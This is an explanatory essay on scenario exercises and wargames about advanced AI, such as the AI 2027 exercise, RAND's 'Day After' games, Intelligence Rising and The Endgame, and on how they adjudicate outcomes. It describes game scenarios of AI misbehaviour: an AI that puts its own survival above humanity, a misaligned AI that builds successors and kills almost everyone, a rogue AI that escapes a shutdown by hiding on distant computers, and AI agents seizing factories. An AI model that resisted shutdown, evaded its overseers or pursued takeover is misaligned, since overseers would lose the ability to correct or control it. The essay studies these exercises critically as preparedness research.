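# Scenario exercises on advanced AI risk and how people judge future AI capability

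## What is a scenario exercise about advanced AI, and what is it for?

A scenario exercise is a session in which people take roles and make decisions in a described future. In exercises about advanced AI, participants usually play governments and AI companies, and sometimes AI systems. The exercises are set in a future where AI has become far more capable. Universities, think tanks and AI companies run these exercises, and participants have included congressional staffers, journalists and researchers from the leading AI companies.

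In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes a session with about a dozen people around a conference table. One played the US president, another played his chief of staff, and a third represented everyone who works on AI safety. Adler played the AI. The players knew that AI would improve at the pace of a published forecast called AI 2027. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and Adler's character became more capable with each one. The players chose what their characters would do, but Adler first had to roll dice for his character's values. He rolled an AI that would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity if it had to pick one.

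Sessions at RAND, an American policy research organisation, look more like government meetings. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which players take the roles of senior members of the US National Security Council. They hear that a massive cyberattack is under way and that nobody can yet tell who is behind it, and they have to recommend a response to the president. In the next round, set about a week later, they learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control.

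Both of these are tabletop exercises, in which people play through a scenario in rounds by discussing it around a table. The format is common in emergency planning. The EA Forum's *Tabletop exercises* defines it as one in which members of an emergency team talk through their roles and responses. A facilitator runs the session and describes what follows from the players' actions. If the player for China orders spies to steal an American company's best model, for example, somebody has to decide whether the theft works and what it leads to. This is called adjudication, and it can be done by rule, by dice or by judgement. In the AI 2027 exercise the facilitator does most of it, and the *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* announcement from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance calls the facilitator "Reality".

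A wargame is a scenario exercise with opposing sides whose decisions change what happens next. Prussian officers used wargames to teach strategy from the late 18th century, with two teams fighting each other on a board. People in the field use "wargame" and "tabletop exercise" loosely, and many exercises are both. Adler's session was both. RAND's cyberattack session is a tabletop exercise but hardly a wargame in this sense, since all the players are on the same side and RAND wrote both rounds in advance.

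### AI 2027

A published scenario describes one possible future and gives dates for its events. An exercise can take its starting point and pace from it. Adler's group used AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit whose director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI.

Eli Lifland, a co-author, retold the plot in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Through 2025 and 2026, the AI systems of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, get better at programming. By early 2026 they speed up progress in AI software to one and a half times what human researchers would achieve alone. Early in 2027, with programming close to fully automated, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's model (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), and the race between the two countries tightens. Each generation of AI now speeds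 up the research that produces the next, which leads in about a year to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at essentially all mental work. But the AI is misaligned, which means it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Warning signs appear inside the company, someone quits and leaks them to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. The story then has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing, the AI builds successors that serve its own goals, companies and governments come to depend on it, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and switches to a safer way of building AI. The new method works, though the company had too little time to be sure that it would.

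*AI 2027* depicts something like its authors' mode, the single most likely year, for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a human), as Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in their notes to the scenario. The authors' medians ranged from 2028 to 2035, so they were not confident about 2027, though the title has misled many readers, including some newspapers, into thinking they were. The median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the chance has reached 50%, and it can fall well after the mode when there is a long tail of later possibilities. For example, a forecaster can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI is more likely than not to come after 2029. Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines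 forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. By mid-2026 the team estimated, in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), that events were moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's speed.

A second reason not to read a published scenario as a plain prediction is that each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that AI 2027 assigns to its AI. But a story that followed the most likely event at every step would probably be too calm. In Lifland's example, some extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening in a given month. The best guess for any one month is that no such event occurs, but over 24 such months the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97<sup>24</sup>, or about 52%. Lifland and his coauthors therefore aimed for a course of events that was plausible overall, and accepted that many of the specifics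 would be wrong.

The original AI 2027 exercise begins in the scenario's April 2027, when a US company has just built an AI that outperforms human programmers and China has stolen a copy. It starts there because, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, this is the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The project expects major governments to consider extreme moves after that point. No two runs of the exercise have gone the same way. In some the AI follows human intentions, in others it is misaligned, and a few have escalated to a world war.

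### Four purposes

People run these exercises to explore what could happen, to train decision-makers, to test a policy and to forecast. People constantly confuse these purposes, often when describing a single exercise, but an exercise that serves one purpose well may be useless for another.

Exploration is the easiest use to justify. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) borrow a list of conditions that make role-play worthwhile: the outcome depends on several parties reacting to one another, nobody can write down all their options beforehand, and large organisations may have to work together. Advanced AI plainly meets these conditions. Several people with conflicting aims will keep disrupting one another's plans, so they are less likely to follow a single line of events, as an expert working alone tends to do. The exercise produces a list of possibilities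 and of decisions that seemed to matter. Strange results are welcome, and one run is enough to produce them, because the aim is only to find out whether a chain of events is coherent.

A training exercise succeeds if people handle a real crisis better for having played. RAND's Rich Girven describes the goal of RAND's exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". Shahar Avin's group at Cambridge wants its game to make radical change from AI feel more plausible to policy teams and students, and to teach them the main lessons of research on governing AI. Designers sometimes give up realism to make the training more useful. Avin and colleagues compressed their game's timeline so that transformative AI arrived within a foreseeable political future, partly for the drama and partly because decision-makers would need the practice most if AI did move that fast. They told the players about this bias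 after every game.

Testing whether a policy helps would require playing the same crisis many times with and without it, and comparing the results. Most published work falls well short of this. RAND's reports collect what players wished they had, such as a faster way to trace an attack or a response plan written in advance. This helps researchers decide what to study next, but a player's wish for a tool is not evidence that the tool would work. RAND's researchers seem to agree. Smith and colleagues, who had four runs, put off judging which policies are best until they have enough runs of one scenario to look for trends. Exercises can also inform a policy proposal more loosely. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040 and making all AI research public, draws on tabletop exercises and conversations with experts at AI companies. Exercises used this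 way are valuable because they can show where a plan might fail, but they do not measure how often it would succeed.

People who run exercises disagree about whether they are useful for forecasting. Girven disclaims that use. Avin and colleagues include prediction in their definition of a role-play game, and cite experiments in which role-players predicted the outcome of conflicts better than people who only thought about them. But even if role-play helps predict decisions, an exercise cannot forecast what its designers built into it. Most runs of the AI 2027 exercise end with superintelligence, which is very little evidence that superintelligence is coming, because the players start with an AI that can outprogram any human and move forward at a pace set by the scenario. The AI Futures Project had also run more than a dozen exercises before it published AI 2027, and drew on them in writing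 it, so a later session that ends much as the scenario does is only weak confirmation of the scenario.

A session in Washington shows how much training can differ from forecasting. In *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?*, a participant describes former officials and well-known AI thinkers playing an exercise modelled on AI 2027. When the AI went conspicuously rogue, the players shut it down in every country and unplugged the servers. They still lost, because the shutdown took a few months and the AI, which was very capable, had by then hidden itself on a few computers elsewhere.

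This is an excellent result for training. An official who has sat through the exercise will remember that shutting down the known servers may not be enough, and may go home and ask how quickly it could be done. That lesson about speed is worth having even if the chance of an AI takeover is small. But the session provides no new evidence that an escaped superintelligence would outmanoeuvre everyone. The AI's actions were a person's idea of what such an AI would do, and the humans' defeat was also an opinion, since the players discussed their position at the end and largely agreed that the AI would probably win. They may be right, but someone who raised their estimate of the chance of a takeover because the humans lost would be counting the players' prior beliefs as a finding.

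### From free-form role-play to standing programmes

The exercises that led to Avin's game began in 2017, when Avin joined a three-person role-play about the future of AI while visiting the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The role-play "did not end well", according to *Intelligence Rising*, a history of the game from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). From 2018 Avin ran free-form versions in which players took the parts of powerful people and did whatever they liked. Each turn covered about two years, and an expert facilitator told the players what resulted from their actions. More than 30 of these events took place by early 2020, with between 3 and 70 participants.

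So much freedom made the games hard to compare and gave the facilitator a lot to do, so Avin and colleagues began to fix the roles, the resources and the paths that AI research could take. An early version had eight roles: the presidents and defence chiefs of the United States and China, and the chief executives and heads of AI research at Alphabet and Tencent. The game became Intelligence Rising, and the charity Technology Strategy Roleplay has managed it since 2022. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues have since published what its facilitators learned.

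RAND came to the subject from national security. It set up its initiative on the geopolitics of AGI in December 2023, according to *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, and adapted "The Day After", a crisis format its researchers had developed decades earlier for other threats. The sessions take two hours and need no preparation, so RAND can repeat them with many groups. By October 2025 it had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios. That month it published its first report on them, *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), about a crisis in which China announces a crash programme to build AGI while an American company claims to have built it already. The count has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. The newest report, also in *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma and three co-authors, 2026), covers 26 games about economic disruption, with players from government,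 business and civil society.

The AI Futures Project has run its own exercise more than 30 times. In a later version, the scenario starts in January 2028 instead of April 2027, and local groups now host the exercise. The project has also looked for a developer to build an online edition in which language models fill the other roles. It hopes millions of people will eventually play, according to *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*.

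AI companies also hold their own exercises. In October 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported on preparations in the industry for the aftermath of a disaster, including a political revolt against AI. Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through a range of possible scenarios, which a spokesperson said "are not treated as inevitable" (Wilkins, 2026, *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*).

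## How is an exercise based on AI 2027 run?

The AI Futures Project has published far more about AI 2027 than about the exercise that goes with it. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* sought a developer for the online edition, and one reader responded by asking for a write-up of the rules, having found "precious little mechanical information" so far. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who have played the game and from groups that have hosted or adapted it. *AI 2027 — A Teaching Walkthrough*, an outside guide to the scenario, reports that the project drew on roughly 25 exercises and feedback from more than 100 people when it wrote AI 2027.

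### Casting the players

A session needs a player for every party that could change the course of AI. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance had parts for the US government, a leading AI company, China, the press and public, and the AIs. It divided the company between its leadership and its safety team, so players can argue with each other over whether to release a model. Disagreements within other groups are easier to miss, because one or two players may have to speak for the whole of China, and in Adler's session one man played the entire AI safety field. Some safety researchers might want a pause while others would want to keep working inside the companies, but that split only appears if the player thinks of it.

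The players in Adler's group drew on their experience in fields such as AI and national security, but suitable people are hard to find. *Scaling Wargaming for Global Catastrophic Risks with AI*, a post from the emergency-response group Sentinel, describes the practical limits of one AGI wargame with human players. The organisers spent about a month of working time on the rules and printouts. They had no expert to play the Chinese government, and sometimes none for the US government or the technical roles. Players forgot about important possibilities or did not know what would be reasonable for their character to do. The lack of expertise probably matters most for China. An American AI researcher who plays China will tend to do what American AI researchers expect of China, and the other players may find this convincing because they share those expectations.

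One participant plays the AI, or several AIs that serve different owners.

### From briefing to debrief

The Montréal organisers recommended reading AI 2027 beforehand. Their session opens in January 2028, when a leading US company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee. It matches the company's best engineers at coding and human experts at a growing range of other tasks. Reading the scenario beforehand saves the facilitator a long explanation, but players then arrive knowing how its authors think the story could end.

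A session takes three to four hours, and each half-hour turn represents one to three months. With an introduction and a closing discussion, there is time for perhaps six turns, which cover 6 to 18 months. Some sessions run longer. A player who commented on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a game designer's plan for a larger exercise, remembered an AI Futures wargame that lasted more than six hours. The same player thought a 90-minute game by another designer had taught roughly as much.

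During a turn the players negotiate and settle on their actions. For example, the president might offer China a treaty while ordering an inspection of the leading company, and the company's chief executive might try to talk the president out of the inspection. The Montréal group asked players to do what their character realistically would, given what that character knows and wants. The AI 2027 exercise is meant to produce a plausible course of events, and a player who wants to win will take gambles that a real head of government would not. A game designer may still find an exercise without a way to win unsatisfying, and *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* favors including one.

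The facilitator then works out the results. If nobody can block an action, such as a presidential speech, it happens. If players contest an action, the facilitator decides the outcome, rolling dice when it is uncertain. The facilitator also plays any role not assigned to a player, which in a small group could include Europe, Taiwan, the courts and the stock market.

The facilitator has a lot to keep track of. The organisers Sentinel describes wanted to track each company's public models, private deployments and use of computing power, but for simplicity they only graphed the best AI inside each project, plus any rogue AIs. So if a player asks how many chips China has left after a blockade, the facilitator will probably have to guess.

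The last turn can leave the result open, as it did in Washington, where the players had to judge among themselves whether humanity still had a chance. In the debrief, it helps to ask separately whether a character made a sensible choice and whether the facilitator's account of the result was believable. If a president signs a treaty and it collapses, the choice may have been good and the collapse may reflect the facilitator's pessimism about treaties.

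### What the scenario settles in advance

The scenario sets the starting date, who is ahead in the race and the timetable of AI progress. The players decide what governments, companies and AIs do, including on treaties, spying, the release of new models and the use of force.

The timetable is best understood as what happens if nobody interferes. In some games, players have interfered by agreeing to pause AI development or by destroying data centres with missiles. The AI Futures Project now defines its forecasts similarly, as the dates when AI would reach each milestone if progress were as fast as technically feasible.

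How much the players can achieve depends heavily on this timetable. One version of the exercise starts about nine months before superintelligence. With turns of one to three months, the players get three to nine turns before it arrives, and a treaty that takes a year to negotiate cannot be finished in time. If AI progresses at 75% of that speed, which is within the project's own estimate of how reality compares with AI 2027, the nine months become twelve and the players get one to three more turns.

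The error could easily be larger than that. Brendan Halstead, one of the project's forecasters, has estimated the time between AI that can fully replace human programmers and AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To allow for things his model leaves out, he caps this interval at two, five or ten years in three quarters of his simulations and sets no cap in the rest. An interval of five years would fill 20 three-month turns and include at least one US presidential election. Over those turns, players might pass laws, see them fail and pass better ones. So when players conclude that there is no time for legislation, their conclusion mostly reflects the assumptions of AI 2027.

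Letting the players set the pace would soon turn a session into an argument about forecasts, and the people who expect slow progress would have little to react to. But it would be useful to run the same crisis at two or three different speeds and see which decisions change. If players want the same emergency powers at every speed, the case for preparing those powers does not depend on the dates in AI 2027 being right.

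### Changing one actor

According to Sentinel, organisers find it laborious to vary the starting situation, the odds that the AI turns out misaligned, or the speed of progress. It is easier to keep the same world and give one character different beliefs.

The AI Futures Project has run variants in which either the US or the Chinese government is far more worried about AI, and far more competent, than the project expects in reality. In the US variant, the government leads an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the Chinese variant, everyone else behaves as usual, and the AIs won easily. One explanation is that the US leads the race and so has something to give up in a bargain, while China has little to offer an American government that isn't worried about the risk.

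That explanation is plausible, and people who had only played the American variant might not have thought of it. But it rests on a comparison of only two games. The AI's goals in the China game also came from a random draw, and a luckier draw might have changed the ending even if China's position had been the same.

The American variant is similar in spirit to *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for delaying superintelligence, which in that story would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the US and China. The project calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, and did not announce an exercise with it. But an exercise based on the plan could show where it fails when people with their own interests have to carry it out. One reader who commented on the announcement thought the weak point was domestic politics. The reader argued that an American government might take over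 the AI companies if voters became frightened enough of AI, and that the scenario leaves this out. In an exercise, someone playing the president might well try such a takeover.

Other groups have replaced the human facilitator. Contrary Research has a game for five teams, set in a world inspired by AI 2027. The teams submit their decisions privately, and an AI game master processes them all at once and narrates what happens next. Contrary Research advertises the game as having no dice and no luck, but luck may still affect the outcome in ways the players cannot see, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt.

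Sentinel's own tool, a chatbot called grim, makes chance explicit. A language model lists the possible outcomes of an action and gives each a weight, the program picks one at random using those weights, and another model works it into the story. Sentinel hopes that automation will allow 5 to 100 times as many serious wargames. That would help with the shortage of runs, but games run by the same model would all share its assumptions about what is likely.

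### The Sentient Futures game

The adaptation with the fullest public record is about animals. Sentient Futures, an organisation that tries to steer the future towards the welfare of all sentient beings, wanted to know whether the animal movement's strategies would still work if AI progressed rapidly. Its *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes a session the organisation held in Warsaw in September 2025, in which 19 leaders of the movement played four rounds in three hours.

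Sentient Futures first ran the AI 2027 exercise unchanged, to learn how the game worked. For the second run, at the Compassionate Futures Summit, it wrote a new starting scenario about animal welfare. It changed the game again for the third run, in Warsaw, to make it more useful and smoother to play. The Warsaw players worked in pairs and represented governments, AI companies, meat producers, alternative protein makers, animal advocates, funders and the media. The organisers assigned roles based on what each person already knew.

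Sentient Futures has published its materials so other groups can run the game. Organisers recruit players with an application form and email them a preparation packet and an article on strategies for animal advocates. On the day, each player wears an identity card on a lanyard and receives a set of probability cards. Each pair gets the starting scenario and a cheat sheet. The organisers show slides explaining the rules and display notes on the time and what has happened. They send out a feedback form afterwards.

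The story began in January 2029 under a Vance administration in the US. China was rolling out Golden Wing, a programme that uses AI to help manage caged-chicken farms, at home and in parts of Africa. In the first round, the US government issued an executive order banning cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells. The ban stalled alternative proteins in the US for the rest of the game. Other governments invested heavily in them, mainly because they feared food shortages.

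Advocates launched huge campaigns against Golden Wing in Africa, but the chicken was cheap and easy to get, and consumers hardly responded. The EU blocked Golden Wing chicken on regulatory grounds, but China got around this by offering a cage-free version. Welfare groups and meat producers began to agree on welfare measures that the new farming systems could monitor. No law or retailer required them, though, and the advocates soon went back to campaigning.

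After the second round, news came that American companies had built AGI. Some of their employees, who cared about animals and had become extremely rich, gave the movement hundreds of millions of dollars. But meat producers were lobbying the US government, which had begun to see some animal groups as a danger to the economy. Several groups and foundations lost their tax-exempt status. A coalition that welfare and rights groups had formed early on became essential once major funders stopped supporting the rights groups. One donor tried to assassinate the president. An agreement to pause AI progress collapsed, China stockpiled food, and by the last round the world seemed to be heading for a third world war.

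This distressed several players. One concluded that the window for influencing the future of animals was closing rapidly, because the movement's normal strategies had no time to work. That may be true, but the game is weak evidence for it. AGI arrived halfway through a three-hour session, so a campaign that needs years of public pressure could not succeed. The animal groups were also badly prepared. One participant doubted that anyone had worked out a proper strategy beforehand, so the session tested improvised campaigns rather than the best ones the movement could run.

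Sentient Futures also found that all of its runs ended with the US and China escalating towards war. But these runs are based on one exercise about a race between the US and China, so it would have been more surprising if the players had ignored the race. The organisers also said that extreme events in the game had come to seem less far-fetched, because an assassin killed the political activist Charlie Kirk the day after they played. His killing only loosely resembles the game's attack on a president by an animal-rights donor, and it is weak evidence about how likely the rest of the story is.

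The loss of tax-exempt status is more useful, because an organisation can examine that risk without believing the rest of the scenario. It can work out how much income it would lose, how long its reserves would last and whether a partner abroad could take over some of the work. Sentient Futures also draws broader lessons, such as building relationships with AI companies and preparing for sudden donations from their staff, but these depend much more on the particular future the players happened to create.

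If they ran the game again, the organisers would make players direct more of their actions at animals, because the AI race took up so much of the session. This would give the animal groups more to do, but it could also remove the game's most interesting result. If governments in such a crisis really would forget about animals, forcing players to consider them makes the exercise less realistic on the question that matters most to the movement.

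### One round from declared action to outcome

In the Warsaw game, animal-rights advocates persuaded vegan employees of a major AI company to go on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming. Sentient Futures reports that the strike worked briefly. The steps and numbers below are invented to show how a facilitator could handle such an action with probability cards.

The advocates announce that they are organising a strike. This is too vague to put a probability on, so the facilitator asks what would count as success. They agree that the strike succeeds if the company stops selling its AI to meat producers by the end of the round. The company's players offer to set up an ethics board instead, and the advocates refuse. Players in five roles then hold up cards with their estimates of the chance that the strike succeeds.

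| Role | Estimate (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Animal advocates | 70% |
| Media | 40% |
| AI company | 30% |
| US government | 20% |
| Meat producers | 20% |

The simplest way to combine these is to take the mean, which is 36%. The median, the middle estimate, is 30%. A third method works with odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so that 20% becomes 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. The facilitator multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root:

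(7/3 × 2/3 × 3/7 × 1/4 × 1/4)<sup>1/5</sup> ≈ 0.53

Odds of 0.53 correspond to a probability of 0.53/1.53, or about 35%.

The choice of method makes little difference with these cards, but it matters a great deal when one player is nearly certain. Suppose the US government's card shows 1% instead of 20%. The mean falls to 32%, the median stays at 30%, and the method based on odds gives 22%. The best method depends on why the player is so sure. If the government is about to order the company to honour its contracts, even 22% is too high, and the facilitator should ask about the order before anyone rolls. If the player just thinks that strikes never work, the median helps limit the effect of one person's strong opinion.

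The advocates want the number to be high and the meat producers want it to be low, so the facilitator might leave out both roles' cards. The original cards of the other three roles average 30%.

Suppose the facilitator settles on a 36% chance of success and rolls two ten-sided dice to get a number from 1 to 100. Anything up to 36 is a success. The dice show 24, so the company suspends its contracts with meat producers. The facilitator then adds consequences that nobody asked for. A rival company picks up the lost customers, and officials in Washington start asking who the strikers are. The next round starts from this new situation.

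If the dice had shown 80, the same declared action would have led to a different story. Even if every player makes the same choices, six contested actions with two possible results each allow 2<sup>6</sup>, or 64, different histories, of which the group sees one.

The dice did not affect how long the advocates' success lasted. In Warsaw, once the companies had AGI, they could replace the striking employees, and the US government ordered them to fire the strikers. If the advocates had waited until then to call the strike, the other players might all have held up 5%.

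## How do exercises decide what happens?

Players in the Warsaw game could hold up cards to help decide how likely an action was to succeed. Other exercises give players less say. Intelligence Rising settles many actions with written rules and dice. In The Endgame, one person decided almost every result. RAND avoids most rulings by writing the whole crisis in advance. Readers need to know which method the organisers used, because an AI takeover is a different kind of result depending on whether it came from dice, the facilitator's opinion or the script.

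### Rules and dice in Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising usually has four teams, which play governments and technology companies. In *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of introductory slides for players, the teams are the US, China, Tencent and Alphabet. Each team has a budget, a supply of AI researchers (called "talent"), and scores for hard (military), soft and cyber power.

A round lasts about half an hour. Each team takes two actions, at least one public. For example, it can use soft power to shape legislation, cyber power to hack a rival, or its budget to hire more researchers. It must also assign all its researchers to projects. Some projects lead to new technologies on a technology tree, a chart in which earlier discoveries unlock later ones. Others turn a technology into something useful. A general language model gives a team an extra point of talent, for instance,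 and lets it develop "Automated Propaganda", which adds a point of soft power.

A team wins if it safely develops AGI or CAIS (comprehensive AI services, a collection of narrower systems that together do the work of an AGI). It also wins if one of its powers stays three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero, or if anyone develops AGI or CAIS without enough safety measures.

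The facilitator settles actions by rolling several six-sided dice, and a 5 or 6 counts as a success. In the version that Avin and colleagues described, a research project gets one die for each unit of talent working on it. The slides give no number for how many successes a project needs. If one is enough, the project fails only when every die shows 4 or less, so with n dice the chance of success is 1 − (2/3)<sup>n</sup>. If it needs two, the chance is much lower:

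| Dice | Chance if one success is enough | Chance if two are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 2 | 56% | 11% |
| 3 | 70% | 26% |
| 4 | 80% | 41% |
| 6 | 91% | 65% |

The number of successes a project needs changes how a sensible team would play. Suppose a company has three researchers and one success is enough. If all three work on the same technology, the company has a 70% chance of getting it. If each works on a different technology, the company has the same chance of getting at least one, and it might get two or three. So unless it needs one technology in particular, it should spread its researchers out. But if a project needs two successes, researchers who work alone will never discover anything. Whoever sets the number of successes required is therefore deciding, probably without realizing it, whether small teams can make breakthroughs in AI.

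The number of rounds also affects whether AGI arrives. Suppose AGI is the fourth technology in a chain, and a company keeps three researchers on that chain throughout the game. Each round it has a 70% chance of moving one step along. Its chance of reaching AGI is about 25% in a four-round game, where it has to succeed every time, and about 75% in a six-round game, where it can fail twice. The chain is invented, but the slides allow four to six rounds, so a host with time for the longer game could roughly triple the chance that AGI arrives.

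Rules like these let people compare games, because every group starts with the same scores and faces the same odds. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) could look for recurring patterns across 43 facilitated games held over four years.

But a pattern that recurs in every game may come from the rules. For example, when the designers put a point of soft power on the card, they decided for the players that AI propaganda changes people's minds, so it would be circular to cite the game as evidence that such propaganda works. The winning conditions on the slides also include ways for each team to win and ways for everyone to lose together, but no way for everyone to win together. The developers report that the companies usually end up racing. They might well race under other rules too, but these rules give players an extra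 reason to do so.

The rules still leave many outcomes to the facilitator. In one online game, run by the co-designer Ross Gruetzemacher, the US had led the other teams into an agreement to stop most research into more capable AI. The player for Alphabet then openly started work towards AGI. Gruetzemacher had not expected this, and he later thought that he should have rolled dice to see whether Alphabet could keep the project secret. China responded by attacking Alphabet's headquarters. The attack left the company with a single unit of talent, so it lost nearly all its researchers, but the rules did not determine that effect. Alphabet then rolled for AGI and failed. The rule in the slides gave it a one-in-three chance if it was rolling one die.

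### What the designers gained and lost

The early free-form games depended heavily on the facilitator's picture of how the world works, which Avin and colleagues call a "world model". They tried to keep it accurate by following research on AI and AI strategy. In one game, three players played the presidents of the US, China and the EU, and the facilitator decided how technology progressed and what the players' actions caused. By 2035 in that game, unemployment had reached 17.1%, but most people were content because of social programmes such as a universal basic income, and China was preparing to build a small city on Mars. A different facilitator could have decided that the same level of unemployment led to riots.

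A single free-form game often touched on five or more subjects from a list that included espionage, unemployment, religion and social robots. After Avin and colleagues fixed the roles and the research system, they began to see patterns across games, though they had played only a few by then. Limiting each team's talent forced players to compete for it, which the designers hoped would make them more creative.

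Structuring the game narrowed the range of roles. The free-form games had included academics, advocacy groups and the United Nations, while the structured game gave all eight of its roles to people at the top of governments and companies. Avin and colleagues list this focus on powerful actors as a limitation. The focus means that a protest movement, for instance, enters the story only if a player or the facilitator thinks of it.

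Players also struggled to choose among the many technologies on offer. Some chose at random, some took the first one that seemed good enough, and others worked toward a particular distant goal. Avin and colleagues suspect that real decision-makers might also be overwhelmed if AI starts to speed up its own development. They may be right, but players who have had an hour to learn a board game are a poor guide to how a company with thousands of staff would choose its research projects.

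Some players went around the rules and invented new products or organisations. This suggests the game is realistic, since real companies do the same. But the technology tree has no odds for an organisation a player has just invented, so the facilitator has to use a world model again.

Playing by the rules also takes four to five hours, or about three in a shortened form. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), Gruetzemacher says the team has put a lot of work into a shorter version but that "it just doesn't work". He also finds that people who play the online edition tend to lose interest or start answering emails.

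The switch to rules was probably worth these drawbacks for finding out how often something happens, but it is less clear that the rules helped anyone find possibilities nobody had considered.

### One person's rulings in The Endgame

D. Scott Phoenix designed The Endgame to show to AI executives at a conference, and first tested it on about 40 people in Berkeley. Teams of about three players represented the American and Chinese governments, investors, the public, the AI, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Over three rounds, players announced actions and made deals, and Phoenix decided what happened.

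In *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a game designer who took part complains that resources did not limit what players could do. The OpenAI team could release a new model, and China could launch a cyberattack on the US, just by declaring it. The designer did not know whether a team could build new chip factories in the Texas desert, or whether it could also do something else in the same round. Players were also confused about whether the AI team represented a superintelligence or people misusing powerful models.

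The US and China went to war early in the game. Later the public team, which had done little for two rounds except complain, launched some sort of coup against the US government. Nobody settled whether it succeeded. A coup would presumably affect the war, so it is hard to say how the scenario turned out.

Another complaint was that facilitators had to rule too quickly. A player who had tried both The Endgame and an AI Futures Project wargame wished that each could respond accurately to creative strategies, but felt limited in both by how little time the facilitator had to decide. Forty people in teams of three make about 13 teams. If each team takes one action in each of three rounds, the facilitator has about 39 actions to settle. The game took about 90 minutes, which leaves a little over two minutes per action, and the players need most of the 90 minutes to negotiate.

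Careful rulings take much longer. War Room (2026), a publication of the US Army War College, describes a wargame in which faculty members discuss the students' moves together, with help from a language model. One of them announces the main results immediately, and the others deliver a detailed report 30 to 60 minutes later. A wait that long would take up at least a third of The Endgame.

The designer would make players spend five resources on large actions: fabrication, infrastructure, computing power, talent and capital. This would make it clearer what a team can attempt, and would stop anyone from building ten factories at once. It would not help much with the coup, because somebody would still have to judge how soldiers, courts and voters would behave.

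Phoenix kept the game so light because he had little time and needed rules that newcomers could learn quickly, as the designer acknowledges. Relying on a facilitator's judgement also lets players try anything. In the four-team version of Intelligence Rising, by contrast, the public is not a team, so a popular coup is much less likely to come up.

Apart from the cast and the opening situation, very little about a game like this can be repeated. Any regularity across games might come from the facilitator. If Phoenix had run ten games and China had lost the war in all of them, that would mostly be evidence of what Phoenix thinks of the Chinese military.

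### RAND's fixed crisis

RAND's "Day After" format needs hardly any rulings during play. RAND used the method to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to cyber conflict, according to its *Strategic Information Warfare*. In the AI version, 10 to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, where department heads prepare advice for the president. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and leads the meeting.

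An expert briefs the group on the crisis and answers questions. The players represent their departments' interests but do not have to imitate any real official. They discuss what the crisis means for national security, consider options their fictional staff has drawn up, and agree on what to recommend. Then the expert briefs them on the second turn, in which the crisis usually gets worse, and they discuss it again. At the end, the facilitator asks them to reconsider their first recommendations. Some groups also work backwards to identify what the government could have done before the crisis.

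The players' recommendations don't change what happens next. In the cyberattack scenario reported by Smith and colleagues, hijacked vehicles, drones and infrastructure have killed 26 people in Los Angeles. One group might want to disconnect every system at risk, while another might prefer to wait for better intelligence. A week later, both groups learn that AI agents have spread around the world and begun to seize factories, and nobody works out how many of those agents the first group's shutdown would have stopped.

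The advantage is that every group faces nearly the same problem. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) could draw on ten runs of a scenario about an AI-generated virus, with 119 participants in total. Getting ten comparable runs of The Endgame would take enormous effort, because each group would face a different situation by the second round.

The runs are still not identical. Smith and colleagues made small changes to their scenario and to the courses of action as they gained experience. The players also differed a great deal. In one run, nine of the 12 were junior analysts, while in another all 11 were current or former government officials. If those two groups disagreed, the cause might be their experience, the revised material or who happened to speak first.

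The format hides the effects of players' decisions. Players can explain why they would shut down a network, but they never face the consequences, such as hospitals losing power. A plan that would fail badly can therefore last the whole session if it sounds reasonable to the people in the room.

RAND's own beliefs shape the script, whose writers decide that uncontrolled AI agents exist within 12 to 18 months, that they can spread across the world in about a week, and that politics otherwise looks much as it does today. The courses of action offered to players also matter, since tired people with only two hours will often choose from the options in front of them. Recording and analysing the discussion requires more judgement. Notetakers record the tools and plans that players ask for, as well as those that the discussion implies would be useful. RAND's analysts then decide which issues the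 players' decisions depended on, and two analysts could easily produce different lists from the same notes.

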